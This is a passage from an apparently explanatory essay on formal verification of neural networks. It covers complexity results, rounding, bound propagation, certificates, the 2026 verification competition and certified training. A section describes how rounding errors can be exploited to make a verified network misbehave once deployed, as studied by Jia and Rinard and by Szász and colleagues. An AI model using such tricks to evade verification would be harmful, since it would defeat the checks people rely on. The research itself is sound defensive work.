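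Tarski's problem apparently remains open, although AI has recently settled several famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis (Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, November 2026). *Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture* (October 2026) still treats Schanuel's conjecture as an unproved assumption. Even a positive answer to Tarski's problem might not lead to a practical verifier, because an algorithm that always finishes can still take far too long.

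Exact training faces the same obstacle. In *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR*, Hankala, Hannula and colleagues (2023) showed that whether an algorithm can solve the training problem for sigmoid networks depends on a restricted form of Tarski's question, in which statements may use "there is" but not "for all". They also proved that no algorithm can solve the training problem when the activation function is sine. As with ReLU networks, this matters little in practice, because training only needs to find weights that are good enough.

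### Curves without exponentials

Smooth activation functions can cause trouble without any exponentials. If a unit can square its input, a few units can multiply two unknowns:

ab = ½((a + b)² − a² − b²)

A verification query can then express any system of polynomial equations and inequalities, so exact verification is ∃ℝ-complete, like exact training. Bournez and colleagues record this result for every nonlinear polynomial activation function, if the network may also contain units without an activation function. Exact verification is also ∃ℝ-hard for functions from which one can define the exponential on some interval. These include arctan, the bell-shaped Gaussian and ELU, a relative of ReLU that outputs e^z − 1 when z is negative.

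The certificates that put ReLU verification in NP don't work for networks with smooth activations. If a network computes x² and the forbidden output is exactly 2, the input √2 is a counterexample, but it is irrational, so its digits can't be written out as a certificate. An activation pattern can't be used instead, because the network isn't made of linear pieces. If ∃ℝ is larger than NP, no kind of short certificate works for all such queries.

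A specification can also introduce curved constraints. For ReLU networks, Wurm proves that violations of local robustness have short certificates if the distance between two inputs is measured as the largest absolute change in any coordinate or the sum of the absolute changes. The proof fails for Euclidean distance because that distance involves squares of the changes.

### Allowing a tolerance

Verification with a tolerance removes the need to settle borderline cases. The user chooses a small positive number δ, and the verifier has to answer as follows:

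| Situation | Required answer |
|---|---|
| Some allowed input gives an output within δ of the forbidden region | "Yes, reachable" |
| Every allowed input gives an output more than 2δ from the forbidden region | "No, not reachable" |
| Anything in between | Either answer |

In *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), Bournez and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete for tanh, the sigmoid and most other common smooth activation functions, even if no hidden layer has more than six units. The theorem requires the activation function to be continuous, easy to compute and not a polynomial, and to have a nonzero slope somewhere. Softmax and attention, two basic components of Transformers, don't meet these conditions. Isac and colleagues cite an earlier proof that a similar problem is NP-complete for networks of unrestricted width.

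The problem is in NP because an approximate calculation is enough to check a proposed input. Suppose δ is 0.01 and the computer calculates the output to within 0.0025. If the true output is within 0.01 of the forbidden region, the calculated output is within 0.0125. If the true output is more than 0.02 away, the calculated output is more than 0.0175 away. The computer can therefore accept the input whenever the calculated distance is at most 0.015, and this rule always separates the two cases. Small changes in the input change the output very little, so the input can also be rounded to a manageable number of digits.

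The problem remains hard with a tolerance because smooth units can closely approximate ReLUs. The smooth function ln(1 + e^(kz))/k differs from ReLU(z) by at most ln 2/k, which is about 0.007 for k = 100. A smooth network can therefore contain nearly the same logic gates as a ReLU network, and in the proof the total error stays too small to change any required answer. With a tolerance, ReLU networks and these smooth networks have the same worst-case difficulty.

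### Delta-decidability

The idea of a tolerance comes from a more general result in *Delta-Decidability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012). The result covers statements built from any functions that a computer can calculate to any desired accuracy, including exponentials and sines, as long as every variable stays within a bounded range. For any such statement and any positive rational δ, the paper's algorithm always finishes and correctly reports either that the statement is true or that a slightly stronger version is false, where the stronger version replaces conditions such as t > 0 with t > δ.

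An example is the sigmoid version of the absolute-difference network, whose output is always 1. Let the inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the statement be that y is always less than some limit c. With δ = 0.01, the stronger version is that y is always less than c − 0.01.

| Limit c | Is y always less than c? | Is y always less than c − 0.01? | Permitted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | Yes | Yes | "The statement is true" |
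| 1.005 | Yes | No | Either |
| 1 | No | No | "The stronger version is false" |
| 0.98 | No | No | "The stronger version is false" |

The algorithm may give either answer only when c is above 1 and at most 1.01. A smaller δ shrinks this range but never removes it. A program that tries to compare y with 1 exactly fails when c = 1. This algorithm can handle that case because a rough calculation of y is enough to show that the stronger version is false.

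For this network, a computer could evaluate y on a grid of inputs. The sigmoid's slope is never more than ¼, so the values on a fine enough grid also bound the output between grid points. This computation always finishes, but with ten values for each of 784 pixels the grid would have 10⁷⁸⁴ points, so practical solvers need better methods.

Gao and colleagues also define a version that weakens the statement instead of strengthening it, which is better for safety because it is exact about the absence of counterexamples. If the statement is "there is a counterexample", the two possible answers are "there is none" and "there is at least a near-counterexample", and the second may be a false alarm. *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) describes dReal, a solver based on this theory that also produces logical proofs of its answers that other software can check.

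### The order of addition

Proofs about real numbers, with or without a tolerance, concern an idealised network without rounding. Deployed networks usually compute with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have 24 significant binary digits. The rounded result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. Take the three terms 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216, where the large number is 2²⁴:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

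(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

In the first line, 16,777,217 would need 25 binary digits, so the computer rounds it back to 16,777,216 and the 1 disappears. A network's formula doesn't specify the order of addition, which depends on the software library and the hardware. Manino and colleagues note that different methods for computing convolutions, the main operation in many image classifiers, give different outputs because they add numbers in different orders.

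Rounding can also break the monotonicity of a single activation function. SoftSign, defined as x/(|x| + 1), is a substitute for the sigmoid that takes less computation. In exact arithmetic its output never falls when x rises, but Manino and colleagues show that it can fall in 32-bit arithmetic. At x = 15 the computed output is 0.9375, but at about 15.000003 it is 0.93749994.

### Attacks on verified networks

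An error of 0.00000006 rarely matters by itself, but someone who chooses the weights can make rounding errors much larger. Suppose an attacker adds the following term to the output of the original absolute-difference network with ReLUs:

1 − ((16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216)

In exact arithmetic this term is 0, so the proof that y is at most 1.5 for inputs between 0 and 1 still holds. In 32-bit arithmetic, with the brackets evaluated as written, the term is 1, so the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0 gives an output of 2.

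Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that networks without such a trap can also be vulnerable. They searched for images that a complete verifier only just certified as robust for already trained networks, then found small changes, within the certified distance, that made the running program output a different class. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results.

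Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that keeping track of its own rounding errors isn't enough to make a verifier safe. Such a verifier correctly bounds the output the network would have in exact arithmetic, but the deployed program's output can fall outside those bounds. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and behave differently in different environments, much like the added term above. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

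A safety margin can close this gap if it exceeds a proven bound on the program's rounding error. The original absolute-difference network never outputs more than 1, so it satisfies the limit of 1.5 with a margin of 0.5. On inputs between 0 and 1, 32-bit rounding changes its output by less than 0.0000001, so the property also holds for the program. The attacker's version has the same margin in exact arithmetic, but its rounding error of 1 exceeds that margin. The bound must cover every order of operations the deployed software might use, and in a deep network it must also account for how each layer's errors pass through all the later layers.

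### Verifying the program itself

The most direct solution is to verify the code with tools made for ordinary software, which model floating-point arithmetic bit by bit. Manino and colleagues tested eight such tools on 912 pieces of neural network C code, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11% of the examples and a wrong one for 3%. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. By comparison, the best verifiers for idealised networks can handle some networks with more than a million neurons.

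Smooth activation functions cause an additional problem. The C language doesn't fix exactly how its standard mathematical library computes functions such as tanh, so the same program can give slightly different results on different systems. When Manino and colleagues supplied the tools with explicit code for these functions, their results hardly improved. However, most of the tools did much better in 2024 than in 2023, after the release of an earlier version of the test set. In theory, exact verification can be harder for networks with few-bit arithmetic than for idealised ones.

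The annual competition for neural network verifiers changed its rules in 2026 because of rounding. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's constraints by a small amount, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. For example, the absolute-difference network never outputs more than 1 on inputs between 0 and 1. With an input tolerance of 0.0001, x1 = 1.0001 and x2 = 0 would count as a counterexample to this true property.

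Under the new rule, a counterexample's input must meet the specification exactly. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of standard software. If the output violates the property without any tolerance, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that reported a proof of the property loses 150 points. A correct answer earns 10. If the output violates the property only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample gets full points, but tools that reported a proof lose nothing. The competition therefore accepts either answer in this range, as verification with a tolerance does.

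Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed software rounds too, so the status of a counterexample very close to the boundary can still depend on how the software does the arithmetic. The rule also applies only to counterexamples. A tool whose proof fails for the running program loses points only if another tool finds an input that shows the failure.

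## Proving properties with bounds instead of exact answers

Most practical verifiers start by calculating a number that a network's output can't exceed, rather than the exact largest output. If this bound is within the limit in the specification, the property holds. Bounds take much less computation than exact answers, and they also work for tanh and the sigmoid, for which no known algorithm settles every exact query. These methods benefit from continuity, which premise 3 treats as an obstacle to reasoning about networks. In a continuous network, a small enough region of inputs produces only a small range of outputs, so one calculation can cover infinitely many inputs without much error.

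### Intervals

Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to get a bound. It replaces every number in the network with a range and does not track how the units are related. For the absolute-difference network with inputs between 0 and 1, it therefore gives the bound of 2 mentioned earlier, which is too high to prove that the output is at most 1.5.

Splitting the range of x1 in half fixes this. If x1 is at most 0.5, the first unit outputs at most 0.5 and the second at most 1. If x1 is at least 0.5, the first outputs at most 1 and the second at most 0.5. The sum is at most 1.5 in both halves, which proves the property.

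If x1 varies over a range of width w, the same calculation gives a bound of 1 + w. Splitting x1 alone therefore takes 100 pieces to prove a limit of 1.01, and it never brings the bound down to the true maximum of 1. Halving the ranges of both inputs gives four pieces, each with a bound of exactly 1. A verifier therefore has to choose which ranges to split, and it can't simply split them all when there are many inputs, since halving the range of every pixel in a 784-pixel image would give 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces.

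### Linear bounds

A better bound keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2, the straight line that meets the ReLU at both ends of the range. Using this line for both units gives

y ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x2 − x1 + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, and the bound equals the true maximum without any splitting. The bound isn't exact for every input, because when x1 = x2 the network outputs 0 but the bound is still 1.

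Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the general form. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any λ between 0 and 1. The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0. The gap there is 0.5 when z ranges from −1 to 1, but only 0.05 when it ranges from −0.1 to 0.1. A unit that stays on or stays off throughout the region needs no approximation.

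A method called CROWN combines these lines across many layers. Like backpropagation, it works backwards from the output:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer.
2. To get an upper bound, replace each unit that has a positive coefficient with its upper line and each unit that has a negative coefficient with its lower line.
3. Collect the terms, which gives a linear formula in the units of the layer before.
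4. Repeat until the formula contains only the network's inputs.
5. Set each input to whichever end of its range makes the formula largest.

The slopes λ of the lower lines can greatly affect the bound. In the absolute-difference network, slopes λ1 and λ2 give the lower bound (λ1 − λ2)(x1 − x2). Equal slopes give the true minimum, 0, while slopes of 1 and 0 give −1. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a verifier can search for good slopes by gradient ascent without risking a false proof. α-CROWN is the version of CROWN that does this. Differentiability therefore helps with verification too, through the derivatives of the bound with respect to its slopes.

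The same approach works for smooth activation functions, because the verifier only needs two lines with the curve between them.

Other verifiers use zonotopes, which describe a set of points with shared variables that each range from −1 to 1. In the example, x1 = 0.5 + 0.5β1 and x2 = 0.5 + 0.5β2. For an input z between −1 and 1, a ReLU's output differs from z/2 + 0.25 by at most 0.25, so each unit needs one new variable to represent this error. When the two units are added, β1 and β2 cancel, leaving 0.5 + 0.25β3 + 0.25β4. This lies between 0 and 1, which is the network's exact range. Deep networks can require many variables, and *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* notes that limiting their number makes the calculation faster but less precise.

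### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose to settle a query, a verifier can use branch and bound, which splits the problem into parts and bounds each one separately. The verifier drops every part whose bound proves the property, splits the others again, and stops if it finds a counterexample. It can split the range of an input, as above, or split an unstable ReLU into its on and off cases. Splitting inputs suits networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, which has five. For image networks, verifiers usually split ReLUs.

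Branch and bound can be complete, because splitting every unstable ReLU gives the exact case-by-case method. Its running time is exponential in the worst case, but it often avoids most of the cases. If the bound proves the property after the verifier has fixed three of 20 unstable units, the verifier can skip the 2¹⁷ combinations of the others.

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, adds the conditions for each split (such as z ≥ 0) to the backward calculation as penalty terms with adjustable weights. It therefore doesn't have to solve a linear program for every part, and a graphics processor can bound thousands of parts at once. The 2025 version also introduced a step that discards portions of a part already proved safe. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that this step cut total running time by more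 than half on one kind of control problem.

### Depth and the size of the region

Errors in the bounds can grow exponentially with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the example of a layer that turns x1 and x2 into x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, both outputs lie between −2 and 2. Applying the layer again gives 2x1 and 2x2, which still lie between −2 and 2, but interval arithmetic gives −4 to 4. After 20 such layers, the true range is ±1,024, but interval arithmetic gives ±1,048,576. The network has no activation functions, so all the error comes from treating each layer's two outputs as independent when they share inputs, and linear bounds would be exact.

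Vorobyov and Ilyushin also tested classifiers of handwritten digits. Replacing some of CROWN's intermediate calculations with interval arithmetic changed the final bounds by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one.

Errors don't always build up like this. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) studies models that read a text one token (a word or word piece) at a time and carry a memory forward. In some of these models, the weights that carry the memory are never negative, so the largest possible memory comes from taking the upper end of every range at every step, and the intervals stay consistent over time. For one such model, Mamba, the amount a token could provably change without affecting the result was 9.7 to 18 times as large 1,024 positions back as one position back, because distant tokens matter less.

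In the same paper's experiments, linear bounds weren't always better than intervals. A hybrid method that used intervals for the intermediate layers and linear bounds for the final result certified 9% to 48% of documents against synonym substitutions, compared with 38.5% to 59% for intervals alone. The models had been trained with interval bounds, which probably favoured intervals.

Bounds also loosen quickly as the input region grows. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, bounded the error of a network with one hidden layer that reconstructs some of the language model GPT-2's internal numbers:

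| Allowed change in each input | Median proven bound on the error |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 68 |
| 0.1 | 320 |
| 0.5 | about 51,000 |

When the allowed change grew 50-fold, the bound grew more than 4,000-fold. A larger region makes more units unstable and increases the approximation error of each. If both effects were proportional to the size of the region, the total error would grow with its square, or 2,500-fold.

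### Lipschitz certificates

Another way to use continuity is to limit how fast the outputs can change. Suppose a classifier gives each class a score and chooses the highest, and every score is Lipschitz with the same number L. Let m be the margin between the highest score and the second highest. A change of size r lowers the highest score by at most Lr and raises any other score by at most Lr, so the predicted class can't change as long as 2Lr is less than m. This gives a guaranteed radius of

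r = m/(2L)

With a margin of 3 and L = 5, the class stays the same for every change smaller than 0.3.

The absolute-difference network has only one output, but it can classify two inputs as "different" when the output is above 0.5. At (0.9, 0.2) it outputs 0.7, which leaves a margin of 0.2. If each input changes by at most r, the output changes by at most 2r, so the classification stays the same for every r below 0.1. No larger bound is possible, because changing each input by 0.1 can give (0.8, 0.3), where the output is exactly 0.5.

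Finding a small enough L is difficult. The usual shortcut multiplies the limits for the separate layers, which has the same weakness as interval arithmetic. In the example, each first-layer unit can change by 2r, and adding two units gives 4r, so the guaranteed radius falls to 0.05. For a network of 20 layers, each with a limit of 1.5, the product is about 3,325. With a margin of 3, the guaranteed radius is then only 0.00045.

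Lipschitz certificates therefore work best for networks designed or trained to have a small Lipschitz bound L. Once L is known, certifying a new input takes a single run of the network.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing adds noise to the inputs of almost any classifier to limit how quickly its class probabilities can change. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The smoothed classifier runs the original one on many copies of an input, each with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added, and returns the most common class. Each class's probability is an average over the noise, so it changes gradually as the input moves, even if the original classifier's output jumps. Evolution strategies smooth a reward in the same way, but add the noise to the weights.

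If the most common class has probability p, greater than ½, the smoothed classifier returns the same class for every input within a distance of

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Distance here is Euclidean, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. The formula comes from the worst case, in which moving the input a distance r lowers the probability of the class from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). This reaches ½ when r = R. For σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.64 when p = 0.9 and 1.16 when p = 0.99.

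Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates a lower limit by sampling. If the network assigns the same class to all of 1,000 noisy copies, then p is at least 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.23 for σ = 0.5. If it assigns the same class to all of 100,000 copies, the radius rises only to about 1.9.

The guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, and it applies to the smoothed classifier instead of the original network. But the method needs no information about the weights and works on large networks. Cohen and his co-authors certified 49% of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at a radius of 0.5. That radius allows one colour value of one pixel to change by half its range, or all 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet input to change by about a third of one brightness level out of 255.

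Two tools in the 2026 verification competition include another statistical method, conformal prediction. It works better on large networks than their exact and bounding methods do, but its guarantees are also only probabilistic.

### The 2026 verification competition

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 queries. α,β-CROWN won, as it had every year since 2021, and settled 3,164 queries (94%) within the time limits, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It also gave one wrong answer.

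Verification with bounds did well on some problems that look very hard in theory. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs, far too many for a verifier to check every activation pattern. When researchers first posed queries about these networks, some took days or never finished. In 2026 the three highest-ranked tools each settled all 186 queries, with a limit of 116 seconds each. α,β-CROWN also settled all 100 queries that encoded 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables.

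But the 94% depends heavily on which queries the competition included. Almost a third of them concerned small networks that classify sentences and have about 4,000 weights. The table shows the winner's results on several of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe.

| Task | Number of weights | What can vary | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Five measurements, within set ranges | 186 of 186 |
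| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 numbers, in a box around a sentence and its paraphrases | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Safety of control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | Two to six measurements, over the whole state space | 12 of 12 |
| Recognising objects indoors | 466,000 to 7.4 million | The camera's position or angle, for example by 0.01 mm or 0.00025° | 99 of 100 |
| Classifying small photographs with vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Every pixel value, by up to 1/255 of its range | 123 of 200 |
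| Classifying large photographs with VGG-16 | 138 million | Between one pixel and the whole image | 18 of 18 |

Queries that cover a network's whole input space appear mainly for networks with few inputs. Queries about images usually cover tiny regions. The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 has by far the most weights in the table, but some of its queries change only a few pixels, which leaves most of its units stable. The vision transformers, which apply the architecture behind language models to images, are about 2,000 times smaller and were much harder to verify.

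The benchmark's designers had already simplified the vision transformers. They had also removed images that an easy method could verify or attack, so the result of 123 out of 200 is for the harder cases. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200. That may be a real advance, but the competition can't confirm it because it doesn't check the proofs.

A deliberately simple entry, SuperSimple, gives some idea of how much branching contributes. It looks for counterexamples with a standard attack, then computes linear bounds without branching. It found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs, and gave 14 wrong answers. Most of the counterexamples were therefore easy to find, but most of the proofs seem to have needed more, such as branch and bound.

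Second place went to vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built in two months, with the AI coding tool Claude Code writing most of it. It settled 3,108 queries, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers. That record doesn't prove that vibecheck is sound, nor would it prove that a hand-written verifier is. In the long term, the organisers want every tool to produce proofs that separate software can check.

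Memory limits the size of the networks that verifiers can handle. In one test by Vorobyov and Ilyushin, bounding a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 units took about 27 GB on one graphics processor. Dividing the work between two processors halved the memory each needed. When they used branch and bound, the adjustable slopes stored for each unit took up more memory than the weights.

### Language models

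Nobody seems to have proved a property of a whole large language model with these methods. Ladner and Althoff report results for models as large as Gemma 2 2B, which has 2.6 billion weights, but their proofs cover one layer at a time and concern networks attached to the model. Researchers train these networks to make the model's internal numbers easier to interpret. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the numbers at one layer from a few active "features" that people can label. A transcoder imitates the multi-layer perceptron in a given layer of the model.

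For each test sentence, Ladner and Althoff recorded the internal numbers at one word for several paraphrases and took the smallest box containing them all. They then proved that everywhere in the box, each number in the attached network's output is within δ of the number it should reproduce. For GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, they did this for transcoders as well as autoencoders, so some of the proofs include parts of the model. For the larger models they verified only autoencoders. Those proofs show only that the autoencoder approximately returns the numbers it receives, not how the model calculates them or what text it produces.

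One of these autoencoders, for Llama 3.2 1B, has 131,072 hidden units and about 537 million weights, nearly four times as many as VGG-16. Bounding it was feasible partly because it has only one hidden layer. When one word in the sentence could change to a synonym, the median worst-case error at layer 1 was at least 0.055, which an attack reached, and at most 0.225, which the verifier proved. When another language model rephrased the sentence, these bounds were 0.187 and 1.935.

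Discontinuity can make bounds worse, as it does for the Gemma autoencoders. Their activation function outputs 0 when its input z is at most a threshold θ and outputs z otherwise, so the output jumps from 0 to about θ. Any two lines that enclose this function must be at least θ apart at the jump, however small the input region is, whereas for an ordinary ReLU the distance shrinks with the region. Ladner and Althoff found a wider gap between attacks and proofs for these autoencoders than for a GPT-2 transcoder, which they attribute to the jump. A verifier could remove the error from the jump by treating its two sides as separate cases, but that requires more branching.

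The attention mechanism in Transformers causes a different problem because it multiplies varying quantities together. If a and b both lie between −1 and 1, then (1 − a)(1 + b) is never negative, which gives the linear bound ab ≤ 1 + b − a. At a = b = 0, this bound is 1, but the product is 0. Huang, Wei and colleagues, in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, propose linear bounds with adjustable parameters to approximate such products more precisely.

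*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) includes proofs about GPT-2's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words the model uses. In the second layer, with perturbations of size 0.001, its method certified 47.9% of 480 queries of one type across five text samples, while CROWN certified 0.2%.

Ladner and Althoff suggest verifying a whole model by linking proofs about its blocks. For each block, a verifier would have to show that every possible output lies inside the box of inputs it has verified for the next block. At the sixth layer of GPT-2, the boxes they can currently handle are about five times too small for this.

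*Veriphi* (2026) describes BEAVER, which verifies generated text without putting boxes around internal numbers. It systematically explores what a language model can generate. BEAVER handles rules for which every beginning of an acceptable text is also acceptable. Once a partial text breaks such a rule, no continuation can repair it, so BEAVER does not need to explore that text further.

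## Training networks so that they can be verified

Engineers can make a network much easier to verify by using a verifier's bounds during training. In certified training, gradient descent reduces an upper bound on the worst loss in a region around each example, rather than the loss at the example itself. The resulting networks are less accurate than ordinary ones. The bounds that work best for verifying a finished network often work poorly for training, which is the most direct evidence of a conflict between gradients and verification.

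### A training step with interval bounds

For a training example with correct answer t, let B be the region of inputs within a set distance of it. The worst-case loss is

max L(f(x), t) over all x in B

Computing the worst-case loss over a set of inputs B exactly is as hard as exact verification, so training has to use an approximation. Adversarial training searches B for an input with a high loss, usually by gradient ascent, and trains on that input. The search can miss the worst input, so it gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Certified training instead uses an upper bound on that loss.

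Interval arithmetic can give this bound. Suppose a layer has weights A and biases b. If its inputs have midpoints c and can each move by up to r in either direction, its weighted sums have midpoints Ac + b and can move by up to |A|r, where |A| contains the absolute values of the weights. Applying the ReLU to both ends of each range then gives the range of the layer's outputs.

Take the absolute-difference network with inputs 0.8 and 0.3 and target 1, as in the earlier backpropagation example, but let each input vary by 0.1:

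1. The first weighted sum has midpoint 0.5 and can move by 0.2, so it lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The second lies between −0.7 and −0.3, so its unit is off.
2. The output therefore lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The value furthest from the target is 0.3, which gives a loss of ½(0.3 − 1)² = 0.245.
3. The lower end of the output is v1(0.7w1 + 0.4w2), because the smallest x1 and the largest x2 give the smallest output. Backpropagation through this formula gives derivatives of −0.49 for w1, −0.28 for w2 and −0.21 for v1.
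4. A step of size 0.1 changes these weights to 1.049, −0.972 and 1.021, and the bound on the loss falls to 0.209.

The bound is exact here because only one unit is on. It is too high when both inputs are 0.5, the target is 0 and each input can again vary by 0.1. Each unit can reach 0.2, so interval arithmetic puts the largest output at 0.4, although the true maximum is 0.2. The bound on the loss is 0.08, four times the true worst-case loss. Gradient descent then shrinks the weights more than necessary, which also lowers the output for inputs that really differ. Interval training tends to reduce accuracy for this reason.

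For a classifier, the calculation uses the lowest possible score l of the correct class and the highest possible score uᵢ of every other class i. The usual loss becomes

ln(1 + Σ exp(uᵢ − l))

If the interval loss is less than ln 2 (about 0.69), every exponential in it is less than 1, so every uᵢ is below l and no input in the region can change the predicted class. In exact arithmetic, a loss below this threshold therefore proves local robustness for that example.

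### The paradox of certified training

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that tighter bounds gave worse results when used for training, even though they prove more about a given network. They trained networks with five bounding methods and certified each network with the method used to train it. The table gives the certified accuracy of their convolutional networks, the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the method proves local robustness.

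| Bounding method | Tightness | MNIST (digits) | FashionMNIST (clothing) | SVHN (house numbers) | CIFAR-10 (photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8 | 52.0 | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 | 47.1 | 23.6 | 20.0 |
| CROWN, with intervals for the hidden layers | 2.15 | 75.4 | 40.0 | 27.5 | 24.3 |
| Zonotopes | 3.00 | 69.8 | 34.0 | 24.5 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 | 31.5 | 23.4 | Out of memory |

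The tightness score reflects how many images each method could certify over a range of radii on one network trained in the ordinary way. hBox follows weighted sums exactly but uses intervals for unstable ReLUs. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and each could change by 0.3 in the first two data sets and by 8/255 in the others.

Intervals are the loosest method, yet they came first in every column. One exception to this pattern is a fully connected network for FashionMNIST, where the mixture of CROWN and intervals reached 41.1% and intervals alone reached 40.4%.

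In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) certified all their networks with the same complete verifier. Training with intervals still did better than training with CROWN, so the choice of verifier doesn't explain the difference.

hBox bounds are never looser than interval bounds, so for any given weights, hBox certifies every image that intervals certify. The best weights for hBox must therefore have at least as high a certified accuracy as the best weights for intervals. Jovanović and colleagues conclude that gradient descent fails to find those weights.

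### Bounds that jump

Part of the reason is that some tight bounds are discontinuous in the weights. For an unstable ReLU, the standard version of CROWN uses a lower line with slope 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller gap. Balauca and colleagues illustrate the effect with a network that has one unit and one adjustable weight w:

y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, for x between −1 and 1

The weighted sum x + w lies between w − 1 and w + 1. If w is 0 or slightly negative, CROWN uses slope 0 and gets the lower bound y ≥ 1. If w is slightly positive, it uses slope 1 and gets y ≥ x + w + 1, which guarantees only y ≥ w. The bound therefore drops from 1 to almost 0 as w rises above 0, although the true minimum of y stays at 1.

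Suppose training has to raise this bound, starting from w = 0.1. The slope is 1, so gradient ascent increases w, and the bound doesn't get back to 1 until w reaches 1. Lowering w by 0.1 would have made the bound jump to 1, but the slope at w = 0.1 doesn't reflect that jump. In a large network, any unstable unit can cause such a jump.

Zonotope bounds are continuous, but they can depend on the weights in a complicated way. The upper line for an unstable ReLU has slope u/(u − l), where l and u depend on earlier weights, and these fractions multiply and add up from layer to layer. Jovanović and colleagues measure this sensitivity by moving the first layer's weights along a straight line and finding the degree of the polynomials in the formula for the bound. The degree is 1 for intervals, while their upper limit for zonotopes is 60,000 in a network with three layers of 100 units. A function of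 high degree can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

They also tested discontinuity on its own by loosening interval bounds on MNIST by an amount that jumped as the weights changed. They compared several versions that were about equally tight but had different numbers of jumps. At one setting, the version with the fewest jumps reached 73.8% certified accuracy. Versions with ten and a hundred times as many jumps reached 32.7% and 20.1%, though these two figures varied a lot between runs. A continuous but looser version reached 45.4%, so tightness matters as well.

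Jovanović and colleagues tried many modifications to repair the tight methods, but removing the jumps often made the bounds looser, and none of the modified methods did better than intervals.

### Smoothing the loss

Balauca and colleagues partly solved this problem by averaging the loss over random Gaussian changes to the weights, which removes the jumps. They estimated the gradient of the averaged loss in two ways. The first is related to evolution strategies and doesn't need the derivative of the bound. The table shows certified accuracy for small networks of about 5,000 to 7,000 weights.

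| Data and radius | Intervals, ordinary gradient | CROWN, ordinary gradient | CROWN, smoothed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.2 | 90.0 | 91.5 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.2 | 66.7 | 74.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.7 | 36.7 | 39.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.7 | 23.0 | 22.2 |

With smoothing, CROWN beat ordinary interval training at smaller radii but not at larger ones. Balauca and colleagues suspect that large regions make so many units unstable that the network needs strong regularisation, meaning training that restricts what it can learn. Interval bounds provide this regularisation, but a stronger penalty on large weights doesn't have the same effect.

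The experiments took a lot of computation for networks of this size. One MNIST run with 256 perturbed copies per step took 304 GPU-hours, and some experiments took more than a week on eight GPUs.

The second way averages ordinary gradients at two randomly perturbed copies of the weights, and is up to 40 times faster. It isn't guaranteed to follow the smoothed loss, since a pure step function has slope 0 at almost every copy, but it worked well at small radii. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, a network with 1.25 million weights reached 59.3%, compared with 56.4% for a leading interval-based method on the same architecture. Computing CROWN's bounds at every step still takes too much computation for the seven-layer networks that researchers normally use to set records.

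The paradox is a real conflict between gradient descent and verification, but it gives little support to the argument that differentiable models are hard to verify. Every network in these comparisons was a ReLU network trained with gradients. The bounds used in training differed, and those that gave poor results were discontinuous or very sensitive to the weights. Smoothing them helped, at least for small regions. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that other causes may contribute.

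### The accuracy lost to certification

The most successful recent methods for ReLU networks combine adversarial and interval training. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises

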